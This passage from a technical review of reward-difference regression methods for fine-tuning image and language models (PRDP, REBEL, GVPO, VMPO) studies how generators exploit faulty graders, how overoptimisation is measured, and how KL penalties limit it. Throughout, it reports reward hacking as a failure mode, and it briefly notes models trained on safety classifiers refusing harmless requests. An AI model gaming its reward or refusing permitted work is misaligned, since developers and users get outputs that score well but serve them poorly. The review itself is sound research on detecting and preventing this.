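| Large set, seen in training | HPSv2 | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 |
| Large runs, unseen Pick-a-Pic prompts | HPSv2 | 0.2665 | 0.2501 | 0.3050 |
| Large runs, unseen photo prompts | HPSv2 | 0.2750 | 0.2093 | 0.3159 |
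| Large set, seen in training | PickScore | 0.2092 | 0.2032 | 0.2424 |
| Large runs, unseen painting prompts | PickScore | 0.2059 | 0.2124 | 0.2448 |

The methods score similarly on 45 prompts. On the large set, DDPO mostly scores below the untrained model, and some of its images are meaningless noise. An exception is the painting row, where DDPO's PickScore rises slightly.

PRDP's gains carry over to new prompts, but the table has no scores from a held-out grader, so hacking remains possible. Deng and colleagues used held-out graders in a separate experiment on the aesthetic predictor, where a much larger beta helped the images keep matching their prompts.

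Deng and colleagues think DDPO failed because each prompt came up too rarely. DDPO draws 512 prompts per round, so over 1,000 rounds each of the 100,000 prompts comes up about five times. That is too few to estimate each prompt's average score as a baseline, so DDPO uses the average over the whole batch instead, which favours easy prompts. To test this explanation, they removed DDPO's per-prompt baseline in the 45-prompt setting, and training became unstable there too.

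PRDP draws each prompt less than once on average, but it generates eight images each time and compares them only with each other. The comparison with DDPO therefore changes both the loss and the grouping of images. Deng and colleagues do not report a run of DDPO with eight images per prompt, which would have separated the two effects.

Clipping matters for both methods. Without it, PRDP was unstable even on 45 prompts, and its images soon turned to noise. With clipping, PRDP was stable at both scales, but DDPO was stable only at the small one.

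Deng and colleagues also compared online training, which uses fresh images, with offline training on a fixed collection. The offline version used 51,200 images from the original model, as many as the online version graded in total, and both made the same number of updates. The online version matched the offline version's final score after about ten of 100 rounds and kept improving. Training on fresh images lets the generator build on its own improvements and on any exploits it has found.

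### When regression is a policy gradient

Regression looks like a different kind of training, but its first update is a policy gradient. Deng and colleagues do not give this derivation, which needs only the gradient of their loss. Take B images from one prompt and define each image's residual as its log-ratio minus its scaled reward:

$$\delta_i=s_i-\frac{r_i}{\beta}$$

The squared error for a pair is then (δ_i − δ_j)². Let g_i be the gradient of the log-probability of image i. The reference model is fixed, so g_i is also the gradient of s_i. Summing over all pairs gives

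$$\nabla\sum_{i<j}(\delta_i-\delta_j)^2=2\sum_{i<j}(\delta_i-\delta_j)(g_i-g_j)=2B\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)\,g_i$$

A bar denotes the average over the group. The last step collects the terms for each image and uses the fact that the differences between δ_i and the other residuals sum to B times the difference between δ_i and the group average.

At the start of training the generator equals the reference, and every log-ratio is zero. Then δ_i − δ̄ equals −(r_i − r̄)/β, and the gradient becomes

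$$-\frac{2B}{\beta}\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i$$

Training moves against the gradient of the loss, which cancels the minus sign. The update raises the log-probability of each image in proportion to how far its score exceeds the group average, which is the policy gradient with a group-mean baseline. Four images with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 get weights proportional to 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. GRPO also divides these weights by the standard deviation of the scores, but the regression does not, so a group of images with nearly equal scores causes only a small update.

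Once the generator has moved, each image's weight is

$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\beta}-(s_i-\bar s)$$

The second term reduces the weight of images that training has already made more probable than the rest of the group, so it acts as the KL penalty. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for fresh samples, the average gradient of such a regression equals that of the reward with a KL penalty.

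A policy gradient needs importance ratios to use old samples. The regression can use them without reweighting because its target holds for any two outputs for the same prompt, whichever model generated them.

### Targets far out of reach

The finite target, which in principle restrains the generator, can hardly have done so in PRDP's main runs. Deng and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their published settings. They set beta to 0.00003 in the small runs and 0.000003 in the large ones with a single grader. If two images differ by 0.01 in HPSv2 score, the targets are about 333 and 3,333. To meet a target of 333, the generator must favour the better image, relative to the reference, by a factor of more than 10 to the power of 144. The published code also averages the log-ratio over the 50 denoising steps instead of summing it, which makes the target for the whole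 trajectory fifty times larger.

The clip range in the small runs is 0.000001 per step. After averaging, the predicted difference for a pair can gain 0.000002 before the loss goes flat. If all 100 rounds moved the same pair by the full 0.000002 in the same direction, the prediction would reach 0.0002. Updates can overshoot the clip range, but they would have to overshoot by a factor of more than a million to bring the prediction near 333.

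With targets this large, the reward term in the weight above is much larger than the log-ratio term. PRDP then behaves much like a policy gradient with a group-mean baseline throughout training. Clipping and the number of updates limit how far the generator moves from the reference model. A longer run with the same beta would move it further, since the penalty would hardly restrain it.

The large runs make one update per round, when the current weights are still identical to the snapshot. According to the published algorithm, clipping cannot take effect at that point, yet Deng and colleagues report, without explaining why, that large runs are unstable without it. If clipping had no effect, the remaining limits were the learning rate, a cap on gradient size and the decision to stop after 1,000 rounds.

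This also helps explain PRDP's advantage over DDPO on many prompts. If both methods in effect followed policy gradients, the group baseline is the more likely cause of the difference. DanceGRPO later trained stably on more than 10,000 prompts using a policy gradient and groups of images.

### REBEL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, developed nearly the same regression mainly for language models. They wanted a simpler alternative to PPO, which needs a value function and so keeps four large models in memory (the generator, the reference, the value function and the grader). For two answers y and y′ to one prompt, their loss is

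$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\Big]-\big[r(y)-r(y')\big]\Big)^2$$

The constant η stands for 1/β, so this is the worked example's loss up to a constant factor. PRDP always uses the pretrained model as its reference, while REBEL uses π_t, the generator at the start of the current round. In each REBEL pair, one answer comes from π_t, and the other can come from π_t or a fixed dataset.

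If each round solved its regression exactly, it would multiply the generator's probabilities by exp(ηr) and rescale them. Ten such rounds would tilt the original model by exp(10ηr), the same as one round with a beta ten times smaller. The loss limits how far the generator moves in each round, but the limit on its total movement from the original model loosens with every round.

REBEL does not clip. Gao and colleagues argue that clipping can't guarantee that the generator stays close to the previous one, treats all outputs alike, and wastes samples by setting their gradients to zero. They rely instead on the squared error to keep each round's change in proportion to the reward difference. PRDP's instability without clipping doesn't refute this, because the two methods use different references and PRDP's targets were enormous. But the argument depends on choosing an η that gives targets the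 generator can reach within a round.

Gao and colleagues also relate the method to older reinforcement learning. Replacing each log-ratio with its linear approximation and solving the regression gives the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by the change in output probabilities rather than in weights. They also prove that if the regression error stays small on the training distribution, at least one of the generators produced along the way scores nearly as well as any generator whose outputs the training data cover. The guarantee concerns the grader's score, so if the grader is faulty, it applies equally to high scores gained by exploiting those faults.

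#### Language experiments

The main test was summarising Reddit posts. A learned grader supplied the reward, and GPT-4, as a held-out grader, then compared 600 of the summaries with human-written ones. The KL column gives the distance from the model before this training.

| Model size | Method | Reward | KL | Preferred to human summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | PPO | 1.74 | 29.3 | 51.7% |
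| 1.4 billion | REBEL | 1.84 | 32.6 | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 2.40 | 64.3 | 53.7% |
| 2.8 billion | PPO | 2.37 | 27.2 | 67.4% |
| 2.8 billion | REBEL | 2.44 | 29.0 | 70.2% |

REBEL beats PPO by about three percentage points but also moves slightly further from the starting model. At 6.9 billion parameters, the two methods perform about equally well. REBEL's summaries win 78.1% of comparisons, against 77.6% for PPO and 77.9% for a policy gradient with four answers per prompt. The PPO and policy gradient figures come from other papers. In a test with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL used less memory and time than either method.

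The DPO row shows that similar rewards can go with very different quality. DPO scores higher than PPO on the learned grader, but its KL divergence from the starting model is more than twice as large, and GPT-4 prefers its summaries far less often. The larger KL divergence is a warning sign that the reward doesn't provide. This isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because DPO learned from a fixed set of human choices and never trained on the grader's scores.

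In a chat experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds. The model generated five answers to each prompt, and the regression used the ones the grader scored highest and lowest. This widens the reward gap, but the grader is also more likely to have overrated the highest-scoring answer than a random one.

| Test | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
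| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's answer, corrected for length) | 22.9% | 48.3% | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult prompts) | 22.3 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, scored by GPT-4) | 8.10 | 8.13 | 8.07 | 8.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.7 | 51.8 | 50.3 | 49.8 |

Most of the benefit came in the first round. After that, the AlpacaEval score rose slightly while scores on the other three tests fell. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts and suggest using more varied ones. Reward hacking would produce a similar pattern, and they do not report the grader's scores by round, which might have helped distinguish the two.

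#### The image experiment

In the image experiment, REBEL and a clipped policy gradient baseline each trained a latent consistency model, an image generator that needs only a few denoising steps, on 45 animal prompts. The reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor's score, and both methods used the same number of graded images and updates. Over three random seeds, REBEL's score rose faster at first, but the two methods ended at about the same level.

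Both methods turned plain pictures into artistic drawings, and REBEL's had lusher backgrounds. The predictor's score does not depend on the prompt, and Gao and colleagues report no other measure of the images in this comparison. The comparison shows that regression can optimise a black-box image grader about as well as a policy gradient, but not whether regression leads to less reward hacking.

### Regression as variance minimisation

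Averaged over all pairs in a group, the squared error has a simpler form:

$$\frac{2}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i<j}(\delta_i-\delta_j)^2=\frac{2}{B-1}\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2$$

The right-hand side is twice the sample variance of the residuals. In the worked example, the residuals are 0.3 − 7 = −6.7 and −0.1 − 5 = −5.1. Their average is −5.9 and their sample variance is 1.28. Twice that is 2.56, the same loss as before. For the best generator, every residual equals −log Z, so the variance is zero. The trainer can therefore make the residuals equal without knowing log Z.

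#### GVPO

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, reached this form from another direction. They observed that many training methods for language models raise or lower the log-probability of each answer by some weight. If the weights for a prompt add up to zero, the normaliser drops out. They chose the weight

$$(r_i-\bar r)-\beta(s_i-\bar s)$$

which is the weight derived above multiplied by beta. The reference is the generator from the start of the current step, as in REBEL.

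Zhang and colleagues prove that the exponential tilt is the only distribution that minimises the expected loss, provided the answers come from a source that can produce everything the reference can. They conclude that GVPO can reuse old answers without importance ratios and that training cannot get stuck at a poorer solution. The second conclusion goes too far, because the theorem is about probability distributions, and training a neural network can still end in a poor approximation. *GVPO++* (2026), which extends the method to training one model with guidance from another, repeats the criticism that GRPO's importance ratios can grow without limit.

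Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics with GVPO and measured 83.8% on the test set MATH500, against 80.0% for GRPO and 64.0% for the original model. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, GVPO reached 20.7% and GRPO 14.8%. With ten random seeds on a smaller model, the gaps shrank to about one percentage point on MATH500 and two on AIME, about equal to or somewhat larger than the variation between seeds.

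In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues removed all the log-ratio terms, leaving only the rewards and the group mean. Training diverged after about a tenth of the steps, and the MATH500 score was 73.0%. Expanding the variance splits the log-ratio terms into one that depends only on the current generator and one that ties it to the reference. Removing either one alone produced incoherent text and a score of zero on all five tests. Beta was 0.1 in the main experiment, far larger than in PRDP, though the rewards were on a different scale.

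Mathematics tests reveal little about reward hacking, because a correct answer is close to what the developer wants. In a more informative experiment on summarisation, GVPO reached an average reward of 5.75, against 4.83 for DPO, and human raters preferred its summaries to DPO's 66% of the time. The higher reward accompanied better summaries in this case, although the human test covered only 100 prompts.

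#### Variance minimisation for images

Ou and colleagues adapted the idea to diffusion models as variance minimisation policy optimisation (VMPO). PRDP adds up the log-ratios of a whole trajectory before comparing images, but VMPO minimises the variance at each denoising step separately. They prove that the variance for the whole trajectory is at most the number of steps times the sum of the per-step variances, so reducing the per-step variances also limits the variance for the trajectory. A small extra network learns the average residual.

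Since the grader scores only finished images, the reward has to be divided among the steps. One version, VMPO-R2G, gives every step an equal share of the final score. Later steps add more noise, so an early step cannot determine that score and some variance always remains. The other version, VMPO-Diff, has the grader score the generator's estimate of the finished image before and after each step, and credits the step with the change in score.

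Ou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2 and generated ten images for each of 100 test prompts. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the last column measures how much the images differ from one another.

| Method | HPSv2 (the reward) | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.237 | 0.03 | 0.272 | 0.439 |
| GRPO | 0.268 | 0.34 | 0.265 | 0.322 |
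| VMPO-R2G | 0.272 | 0.34 | 0.271 | 0.367 |
| VMPO-Diff | 0.282 | 0.50 | 0.262 | 0.292 |

VMPO-Diff reached the highest reward but had the lowest CLIPScore and diversity. Ou and colleagues conclude that both VMPO and GRPO are prone to reward hacking. The hacking would not have been visible in the ImageReward scores, since they rose along with HPSv2 and both graders were trained on human preferences. VMPO-R2G did better than GRPO, with a slightly higher reward, clearly more diversity and a CLIPScore almost equal to the original model's. Both versions of VMPO share the same kind of regression loss, so using regression instead of a policy gradient cannot by itself explain why VMPO-Diff had lower CLIPScore and diversity than VMPO-R2G.

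## What exploitation looks like and how it is measured

A generator can exploit a faulty grader whether it is trained with policy gradients or regression, and the damage depends largely on the grader. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, human experts labelled collapsed images from several training methods. Training against a given grader produced much the same visible faults whichever method was used. All of those methods backpropagated through the graders, but some of the same faults also appear under reinforcement learning.

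### Symptoms by type of grader

Training on preference scores tends to produce vivid colour and a repeated style. Hong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on HPSv2 led to over-saturated images with striking backgrounds and badly placed or malformed objects. Harsh sharpening and vertical stripes appeared in the Pareto-guided experiments. Repetition is harder to spot in a single picture. Flow-GRPO training on PickScore produced nearly identical faces, any one of which might look fine alone.

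The LAION aesthetic predictor scores images without using the prompt, so a generator can raise its score while its images drift from what the user asked for. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on this predictor with several methods until the score rose from 5.5 to about 6. Under TDPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, the CLIP score for fit with the prompt fell from 0.243 to 0.232, and LPIPS, which measures how different images look from one another, fell from 0.646 to 0.517. A stronger KL penalty can reduce the drift from the prompt, as PRDP's aesthetic experiment showed.

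Graders that check for requested objects instead push generators towards plain scenes with those objects in the middle, because a background adds nothing to the score. Hong and colleagues also found duplicated and distorted objects, which a detector may still recognise. Training on text recognition alone blurred the backgrounds and added noise.

Using CLIP as the reward produced pixelated textures and blurred detail in the Pareto-guided experiments. In language models, symptoms include longer answers and, when the grader is a safety classifier, refusals of harmless requests.

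Structural faults appeared under every grader that Hong and colleagues tried. Their examples include warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

### One generator trained on several graders

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which makes an image token by token as a language model writes text, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They compared five rewards:

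- HPSv2.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.
- The four graders of an earlier system, T2I-R1, which are HPSv2, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about the image.

Training ran for about 3,000 steps, but scores under HPSv2 began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on a grader mainly improved scores of the same kind. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that grader's score, while scores from HPSv2, the aesthetic predictor and DeQA (a measure of image quality) fell. Scores from PickScore and two vision-language graders, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO gave smaller and steadier gains, but the colours stayed saturated.

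Hong and colleagues then tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images for consistency with the prompt (70% of the overall score), realism (20%) and aesthetic quality (10%). The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the arrows show the effect of adding ArtifactReward, their proposed remedy.

| Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Overall |
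|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 → 0.426 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 → 0.447 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.442 → 0.467 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.478 → 0.478 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 | 0.516 → 0.523 |
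| T2I-R1's four graders | 0.466 → 0.495 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 | 0.516 → 0.535 |

Training on HPSv2 alone made the larger model's images prettier but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. The same training improved the smaller model, whose realism score rose from 0.36 to 0.45 and overall score from 0.28 to 0.36. In DanceGRPO, training also harmed FLUX but improved the much weaker Stable Diffusion v1.4. A weak generator may have so many real faults that even a crude grader helps correct them.

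Fine-tuning on the combined rewards improved on the original model in all four ratings, but Hong and colleagues call combining rewards a partial remedy because the structural faults remained. Most graders' scores barely change in response to such faults. On the 202 pairs of clean and faulty images described earlier, Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did in 149.

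ArtifactReward uses an open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues improved the prompt without changing the model's weights. An automatic procedure collects images that the model misjudges with the current prompt, has a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the best versions. It needs only about 200 labelled images. The final prompt includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, against 133 for ImageReward, the best of the existing graders.

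Adding ArtifactReward raised realism under every reward but usually lowered aesthetic quality somewhat. GPT-4o and other vision-language models rated the trained generators, but no people did. ArtifactReward is also a vision-language model's answer to a question, so these tests could miss faults that such models commonly overlook.

### Prompts with different ceilings

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* proposes two causes of hacking: a single target for all prompts, and weak graders. The argument about targets starts from the observation that some prompts allow higher scores than others. Many methods that backpropagate through graders nevertheless minimise the same loss for every prompt:

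$$\mathcal{L}(x)=C-\sum_k w_kR_k(x)$$

Here R_k is the score from grader k, w_k is its weight and C is a constant. Suppose acceptable pictures of a foggy street never score above 0.80, while acceptable pictures of a parrot reach 0.95. If C is 0.95, the loss for the street is zero only at a score that no acceptable picture of it reaches, so training that keeps reducing the loss must eventually produce an unacceptable picture.

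The paper presents this as a proof, but the constant C cannot be the cause, because its gradient is zero and any other value would produce the same updates. The pressure comes from the loss, which falls as the score rises, however high the score already is. The claim that quality suffers above the ceiling is also nearly true by definition, because the ceiling is the highest score of any acceptable image.

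The argument about weak graders is based on how often each grader agrees with human choices between images. CLIP agreed 60.3% of the time, HPSv2 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. ICT scores how much of the prompt's content appears in the image, and HP predicts human preference. The paper's first author also led the earlier work that introduced ICT, HP and one of the two test datasets, so an independent ranking would be stronger evidence.

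The proposed remedy, PG-OT, addresses both causes:

1. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for each prompt and all four graders score them. PG-OT keeps the scores of every image that no other image dominates, meaning that no other does at least as well on all graders and better on one. These scores form the prompt's Pareto front.
2. Training moves the scores of new images towards the front. Optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, pairs the images with points on the front.
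3. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o inspects sample images for known signs of collapse. If it finds any, training drops the grader responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.
4. Once the remaining graders are stable, training takes its targets from the best of the newly generated images.

In the main run, training dropped HPSv2 at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving ICT and HP. GPT-4o's judgments matched human experts' on 90.5% of 200 test images. PG-OT backpropagates through the graders, so it does not work with black-box graders as it stands.

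An average score can rise even when most images do not improve. After training on HPSv2 alone, the average CLIP score rose from 0.337 to 0.350, but only 37% of images scored higher than the original model's. The paper therefore reports the share of images that improve on every grader (the joint domination rate) and the share that worsen on every grader (the joint collapse rate). If four graders' verdicts were independent coin flips, each rate would be about 6%.

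| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 alone | 20.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum of all four graders | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Prompt-specific targets only | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Prompt-specific targets, weak graders removed | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Prompt-specific targets alone most directly test the argument about ceilings. They beat the weighted sum on ICT and HP, but far fewer images improved on all four graders and nearly three times as many worsened on all four. Removing weak graders then doubled the share that improved on all four. These results support the argument about weak graders better than the one about ceilings.

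### The same reward at every denoising step

Yan and colleagues argue that generators learn to take shortcuts because the finished image's score is usually applied to every denoising step. Early steps work on nearly pure noise and have little to do with the final score, while late steps can change only details.

SGPO divides denoising into three stages based on the noise level and how the CLIP score of the estimated finished image is changing. It rewards early steps for moving away from the starting noise. For middle steps, it uses the grader's score plus a bonus for changes that improve the fit with the prompt. It penalizes late steps for departing from what the pretrained model would have produced.

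Yan and colleagues sensibly compared methods at about the same aesthetic score, since a method that had trained less would otherwise look less prone to reward hacking. The table shows four of the 12 other measures they report.

| Method | Aesthetic score (the reward) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | CLIP | LPIPS (variety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.51 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 0.243 | 0.646 |
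| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 0.239 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.793 | 0.271 | 0.242 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 0.232 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.653 |

SGPO did well, but it changes several things at once. In a separate test with PickScore as the reward, the middle-stage reward alone left the CLIP score at the baseline value of 0.239. Adding the late-stage reward raised it to 0.244. The late-stage reward pulls images towards those of the pretrained model, much as a KL penalty would, so varying the reward between steps may have contributed little to the better fit with the prompt.

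Other results also count against the explanation. VMPO-Diff gave each denoising step its own reward, yet it showed more signs of hacking than VMPO-R2G, which split the score equally. However, VMPO-Diff also reached a higher reward. Janus-Pro has no denoising stages, but training still led it to exploit its graders. Its training also used one score for the whole image, though.

### How true quality changes as optimisation proceeds

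Researchers first measured exploitation carefully in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022; a different team from the one behind REBEL) avoided the cost of human labels by using a grader with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The grader picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy graders on up to 90,000 of those choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold reward.

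They used PPO and also best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The starting model has a reward of zero. The coefficient α controls the early gains, and β (not the KL weight here) controls how quickly they turn into losses. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning each have their own values of α and β. The gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5 and falls back to zero by d = 12.2.

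Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so the two methods may exploit the proxy to different degrees at the same KL divergence.

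Simple random error in the proxy would not explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is real, and the gold reward keeps rising. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy must have another kind of error, such as a systematic preference for some bad answers.

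At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

#### The same curve without a separate grader

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn directly from a fixed set of human choices. They trained language models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of beta. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, instead of using a gold reward.

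As KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most models performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as Gao's reinforcement-learning formula, so the data support the rise and fall more firmly than they support either formula.

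IPO's loss is the squared error from reward-difference regression with every reward difference set to 1:

$$\big(\beta(s_w-s_l)-1\big)^2$$

Here s_w and s_l are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. DPO's loss always falls as the gap between them widens, while IPO's rises again once the gap exceeds 1/β. At the same β, IPO models generally stayed closer to the reference model, and the largest showed little or no decline. The finite target may have helped, although in PRDP's main runs it was too far away to matter.

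Neither a model's training loss nor its accuracy in ranking the human choices was a good predictor of its win rate, so a developer who tracked only those two measures would not know when to stop training.

#### The amount of preference data

More recent work asks how the peak depends on the amount of data behind the grader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a law in which the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

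$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

M is the number of human comparisons used to train the grader, and K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the reference brings no more true reward and risks exploitation. Adding comparisons raises the peak true reward only slowly. If the peak were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

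Aouad and colleagues tested how peak reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The square root fit more clearly better for the two larger proxies. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers without training a generator, and they again used a gold model in place of human judges.

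### Shared blind spots and human evaluation

All these measurements require a second judge whose errors differ from the grader's. Common preference graders may share errors because most use CLIP as a backbone. ImageReward does not, but like HPSv2 and PickScore, it was trained on human choices between generated images.

The choice of held-out grader can determine whether training appears to have helped or hurt. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, 400 steps of training on CLIP alone raised the CLIP score by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, while HPSv2 fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. A researcher who had held out only ICT would have reported an improvement. Training on HPSv2 alone raised ImageReward and the aesthetic score but slightly lowered PickScore, even though PickScore and HPSv2 are both versions of CLIP. A held-out grader that shares a backbone with the training grader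 can therefore still reveal a problem if it was trained on different data, and one with a different backbone may miss it.

Gold-reward experiments have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues used proxies and a gold model from the GPT-3 family, and an error common to both would count as true quality. Aouad and colleagues used Qwen proxies and a Llama gold model, which makes shared errors less likely, but people might still disagree with the gold model.

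Human judges can notice faults that nobody designed a grader to detect. In one Pareto-guided run, experts placed a collapse at step 200 and attributed it to HPSv2. The averages and spreads of the four graders' scores showed no clear break at that point. The KL divergence of scores from a reference distribution jumped for all four graders, so it did not show which one was responsible. The experts' attribution is also open to question, because the average HPSv2 score for the prompt in that analysis fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500, whereas an exploited score should rise.

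Human studies are usually small. In one, ten annotators compared PG-OT with alternatives on prompts from a set of 300, judging visual appeal and fit with the prompt. They preferred PG-OT to the original model 76.3% of the time and to the model trained on HP alone 61.3% of the time. All seven published win rates are multiples of 1/93, which suggests that PG-OT was compared with each alternative only 93 times. If so, the 61.3% figure has a standard error of about five percentage points.

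The instructions given to judges also matter, because judges who put attractiveness first, as HPSv2's annotators did, would probably approve of many images that exploit HPSv2. Judges also need to see several images from each generator for the same prompt, side by side, because comparing one image from each cannot reveal a loss of variety.

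## The penalty for leaving the original model

Held-out graders and human judges can detect exploitation but don't stop it. To prevent it, trainers most often use the KL penalty, which grows as the generator's outputs become less like the original model's.

### Three kinds of image

Suppose for some prompt the original model makes an ordinary image 98% of the time and a good one about 2% of the time. Once in a million times it makes an image that exploits a fault in the grader. The grader gives the ordinary image a 5, the good one a 6 and the exploiting one an 8. People would agree with the scores for the ordinary and good images but give the exploiting one only a 2.

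The best generator under a KL penalty is the exponential tilt, which multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by exp(reward/beta) and rescales them. Relative to an ordinary image, a good image becomes more likely by a factor of exp(1/beta), and an image that exploits the grader by a factor of exp(3/beta). These factors are about 2.7 and 20 at beta 1, and about 22,000 and 10 trillion at beta 0.1.

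| Beta | Ordinary | Good | Exploiting | Grader's average score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 98% | 2% | 0.0001% | 5.02 | 5.02 |
| 1 | 94.7% | 5.3% | 0.002% | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 62.7% | 35.9% | 1.4% | 5.40 | 5.32 |
| 0.2 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 6.77 | 4.05 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | 0.004% | over 99.9% | 8.00 | 2.00 |

As beta decreases, true quality rises and then falls, the same pattern as in the over-optimisation curves. A beta of 0.3 is close to the best choice, but 0.2 already leaves people worse off than no training. The grader's column doesn't show this decline.

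An exploit's rarity gives little protection because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. If the original model makes the exploiting image once in a million samples, a generator that always makes it has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, and gains about 3 points. When beta is below 3/13.8, or about 0.22, that generator scores higher than the original model even after the penalty is subtracted. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, the threshold would fall only to about 0.14.

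*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a general theorem that a sufficiently capable optimiser ends in catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. For some proxies, however, limited optimisation improves on the starting point.

The table describes the ideal solution, which training may never reach. PRDP's small runs graded 51,200 images each. If one image in a million exploits the grader, a run of that size has about a 5% chance of containing at least one such image. But an exploit can become common gradually if training first reinforces images that resemble it and score slightly above average.

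### PRDP with a small and a large beta

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of beta using the LAION aesthetic predictor. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 45 prompts, each just the name of an animal, for 250 rounds of 512 graded images. Their held-out graders were HPSv2 and PickScore, which, unlike the predictor, take the prompt into account.

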